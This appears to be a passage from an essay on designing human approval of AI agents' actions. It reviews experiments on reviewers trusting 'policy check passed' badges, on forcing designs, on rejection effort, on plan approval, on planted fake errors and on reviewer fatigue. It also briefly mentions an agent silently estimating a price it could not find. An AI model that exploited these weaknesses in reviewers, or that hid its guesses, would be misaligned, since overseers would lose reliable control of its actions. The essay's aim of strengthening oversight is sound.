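When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People found it 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 49% of the time with no AI at all, so the designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay.

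Forcing people to think may also have made them less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% of the time with immediate suggestions. By a rough calculation, people using the forcing designs must have done about five percentage points worse on the questions the AI got right, though that could be chance. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be wrongly doubting a correct permission check.

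The better a design helped people resist the AI's wrong suggestions, the less they liked it and the harder the task felt. They also found the forcing designs more complex. On average, though, the dislike was mild. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the forcing designs 3.62 and the immediate suggestions 3.78, which isn't a significant difference.

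The meal task took only about 15 minutes, and even mild dislike could matter a lot over a working day. In OpenAI's illustration of its coding agent, 720 actions need approval, and a 30-second wait before each would add six hours. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already begin with permission prompts switched off, so people would probably switch off slower prompts too.

The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which the researchers measured. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy it. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got much better at spotting the right ingredient, so they differed mainly in the second, more intricate step of choosing a substitute.

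Deciding first seems to suit badges, because the reviewer wouldn't be in the position of the nurse who already knows a colleague's answer. An engineer would judge the deletion before seeing the result of the policy check. But hiding the badge doesn't hide the agent's proposal, which itself suggests that deleting the backups is a good idea. The engineer would also have to think about permissions before learning that the check had covered them, so the check would save less time than intended.

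### Making it easier to say no

Reviewers also respond to how much work an objection creates. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with data labels that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, tested this with 2,784 people. They looked at tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each one was correct. To reject a figure, half of them only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

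People who had to type a replacement objected less often. They let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at judging the figures.

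An approval screen discourages rejection if approving takes one click but rejecting means writing the agent new instructions. This is a problem when a wrong approval would do more damage than a needless rejection. If the reviewer needlessly stops the agent from deleting the old backups, the company pays for another day's storage, but if the reviewer misses a problem, the company could lose its data. A company could even out the work by asking for a short reason either way, or by letting the reviewer reject with one click and explain later.

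Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Half the participants heard that the most accurate 10% would earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 for the task. The bonus may have been too small, or too unlikely, to matter. People may also have been trying their best already, since some errors were hard to see. They caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. Judging whether a deletion is wise is much more like catching the second kind of error, and a bonus won't give reviewers knowledge they don't have.

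Some participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views were more accurate, mostly because they let fewer wrong figures through, although they also rejected more correct ones. A company might therefore want a sceptic to approve its riskiest actions. But the researchers couldn't assign people their attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making a trusting reviewer more sceptical would help.

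It may be hard to make reviewers more careful by showing them errors early on. In one experiment, the first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, and this didn't change how well people judged the next seven. But nobody told participants how they had done, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious.

### Asking people to approve a plan

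A reviewer might do better approving a plan, such as "free up space in the archive store this week", than approving one command at a time, because the plan might bring the migration to mind. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though not necessarily for safety reasons.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites for *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They compared four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions when they did appear.

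A plan may therefore help by steering the agent away from trouble early, without making anyone a better reviewer later. Whether people stepped in also depended on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, and a deletion marked "policy check passed" seems not to need it.

Approving the plan could itself act like a badge. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight happens before the agent starts, when they set limits and work on the plan with it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the same research found that developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Someone who approved "free up space" on Monday may therefore see a deletion on Thursday as already approved.

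Plans also leave out choices that come up only during the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch the agent work and read its record of every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

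The full record was too long to read comfortably, so in the second study the researchers tried three kinds of summary. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people's explanations support the idea that the kind of summary mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

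The third study tested a new interface built around the list. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was uncertain, or a red cross if the answer contradicted it. The researchers placed these marks by hand, following the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. This is one of the few experiments in which people reviewed an agent's work with and without something much like a badge.

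Each person judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They judged 73% correctly with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface did better only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, which had happened twice with the old one.

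People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The main change was that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of seven with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Both differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The researchers still found the rise in confidence worrying and suspect that the green check marks contributed to it. One participant said of the system that "it's 100% confident [with] the check mark".

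The new interface also added links, highlights and the list of assumptions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the check marks. People particularly liked the list, and in the second study some used it to find errors. The list may have made people more careful while the check marks made them less careful, leaving the number of errors caught unchanged. A design with the list but no check marks would be worth trying.

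### Planting errors on purpose

Airport baggage screeners also look for something that is rarely there. To keep them alert, many airports use software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. A company could do the same by adding unwise requests to its agent's real ones, provided they can't do any damage if approved.

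In the earlier worked example, with out-of-scope errors at 1% of actions, 12 of the 982 requests that reach the reviewer are bad. Adding 50 harmless fakes would raise the share of bad requests from about 1.2% to 6%. If people miss fewer faults when faults are more common, as they do in visual searches, the reviewer should catch more of the real ones too. The company could also use the fakes to estimate what share of bad actions its reviewers catch, which it can't learn from approval rates. With only 50 fakes, the estimate would be rough. If reviewers caught 60% of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

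I have no direct evidence on how well planted errors work for people reviewing AI agents. The nearest evidence is from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers fixed more hidden defects after seeing their first-round results, though practice could explain the improvement. In interviews before that experiment, one person recalled that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, the effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off after a single correct task. If that's typical, planting one fake in every 20 requests wouldn't keep reviewers careful for most of the real ones.

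To be useful, the fakes would also have to be requests that every rule allows but that are still bad ideas, such as deleting files that another team will need next week. Whoever writes that fake would have to know the other team's plans. A request with an expired permission is easier to plant, but the policy check would have stopped it anyway. If all the fakes look alike, reviewers may learn to spot fakes without getting any better at spotting unwise deletions.

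### Treating attention as a budget

All of these remedies take up a reviewer's time, and someone who has to think hard about every request may soon stop thinking hard about any of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this by treating attention as a limited supply. The chance that the reviewer catches a bad action on their ℓth request of the day is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting tired. Up to that point, they catch every bad action. After that, their chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

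Suppose C is 25 and the agent sends 100 requests. A bad action at a random place in the queue has about a 56% chance of being caught. With only 50 requests, the chance rises to 87%. So reviewing only half the requests and letting the rest through would catch more bad actions if the reviewed half contains more than about 64% of them.

In the paper's simulation with that capacity, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. Sending the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%. These figures depend on the assumed decline in attention, and no human reviewers took part. The "reviewers" whose agreement reached only 0.52 were language models playing different characters. Anthropic's paid testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but they started by catching about 17%, compared with 100% in the simulation.

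A badge is a poor way to choose which requests people can skip, because the policy check doesn't detect out-of-scope errors. If a reviewer skipped half the requests because they had badges, they would probably see only about half of those errors. They would catch 87% of that half, or about 44% of the total, compared with 56% if they looked at every request. A company would do better to sort requests by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. A request to delete backups would then always go to a person.

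Jain and colleagues provide some evidence from real people that sorting can work. Their fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when raters took over the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and to 91.3% when those raters also saw the quotations. But the fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was correct, whereas a policy check's result doesn't help reviewers find errors outside its scope.

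Companies can also divide the reviews among more people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise when they are tired. In the model, one person who reviews all 100 requests catches 56% of the bad actions, while two people who review 50 each would catch 87% with no more reading in total. Asking both to approve every request would just tire them both.

### Rewriting the badge

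For the old backups, the line "policy check passed" could become something like this:

> This action would permanently delete 14 backups from the archive store. A check against the storage team's rules found that the agent has permission to delete these files and that all 14 are past their retention date. The check did not cover whether anyone still needs them, which is for you to decide. What work in the next few days could need these backups, and who would know?

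This proposed label has not been tested. It states what the check established and leaves out the green mark and the word "passed". It names the team behind the rules because labels seem to work better on people who trust the issuer. Unlike "Please review carefully", the last line gives the reviewer a specific thing to find out.

The line about what wasn't checked may have very little effect by itself. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a similar warning and still missed most of the hidden defects, and the word "Verify" made no significant difference to Skitka's students. The Microsoft studies are slightly more encouraging. One participant preferred the list of requirements and assumptions because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find".

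We shouldn't assume the screen would ask about tomorrow's migration, because a company that knew to ask could have built the question into the check. The question has to suit any deletion of backups, so the engineer's answer will tend to be general too. After fifty deletions, the engineer may stop reading the question, so the company should probably save it for actions that nobody can undo.

The company could also ask for the answer before showing the results of the check, and require one whether the engineer approves or rejects. These changes would draw on the experiments on deciding first and on the effort of objecting. But an engineer in a hurry could easily get around them by typing "nothing planned" without opening the schedule, and the backups would be gone before the migration began.
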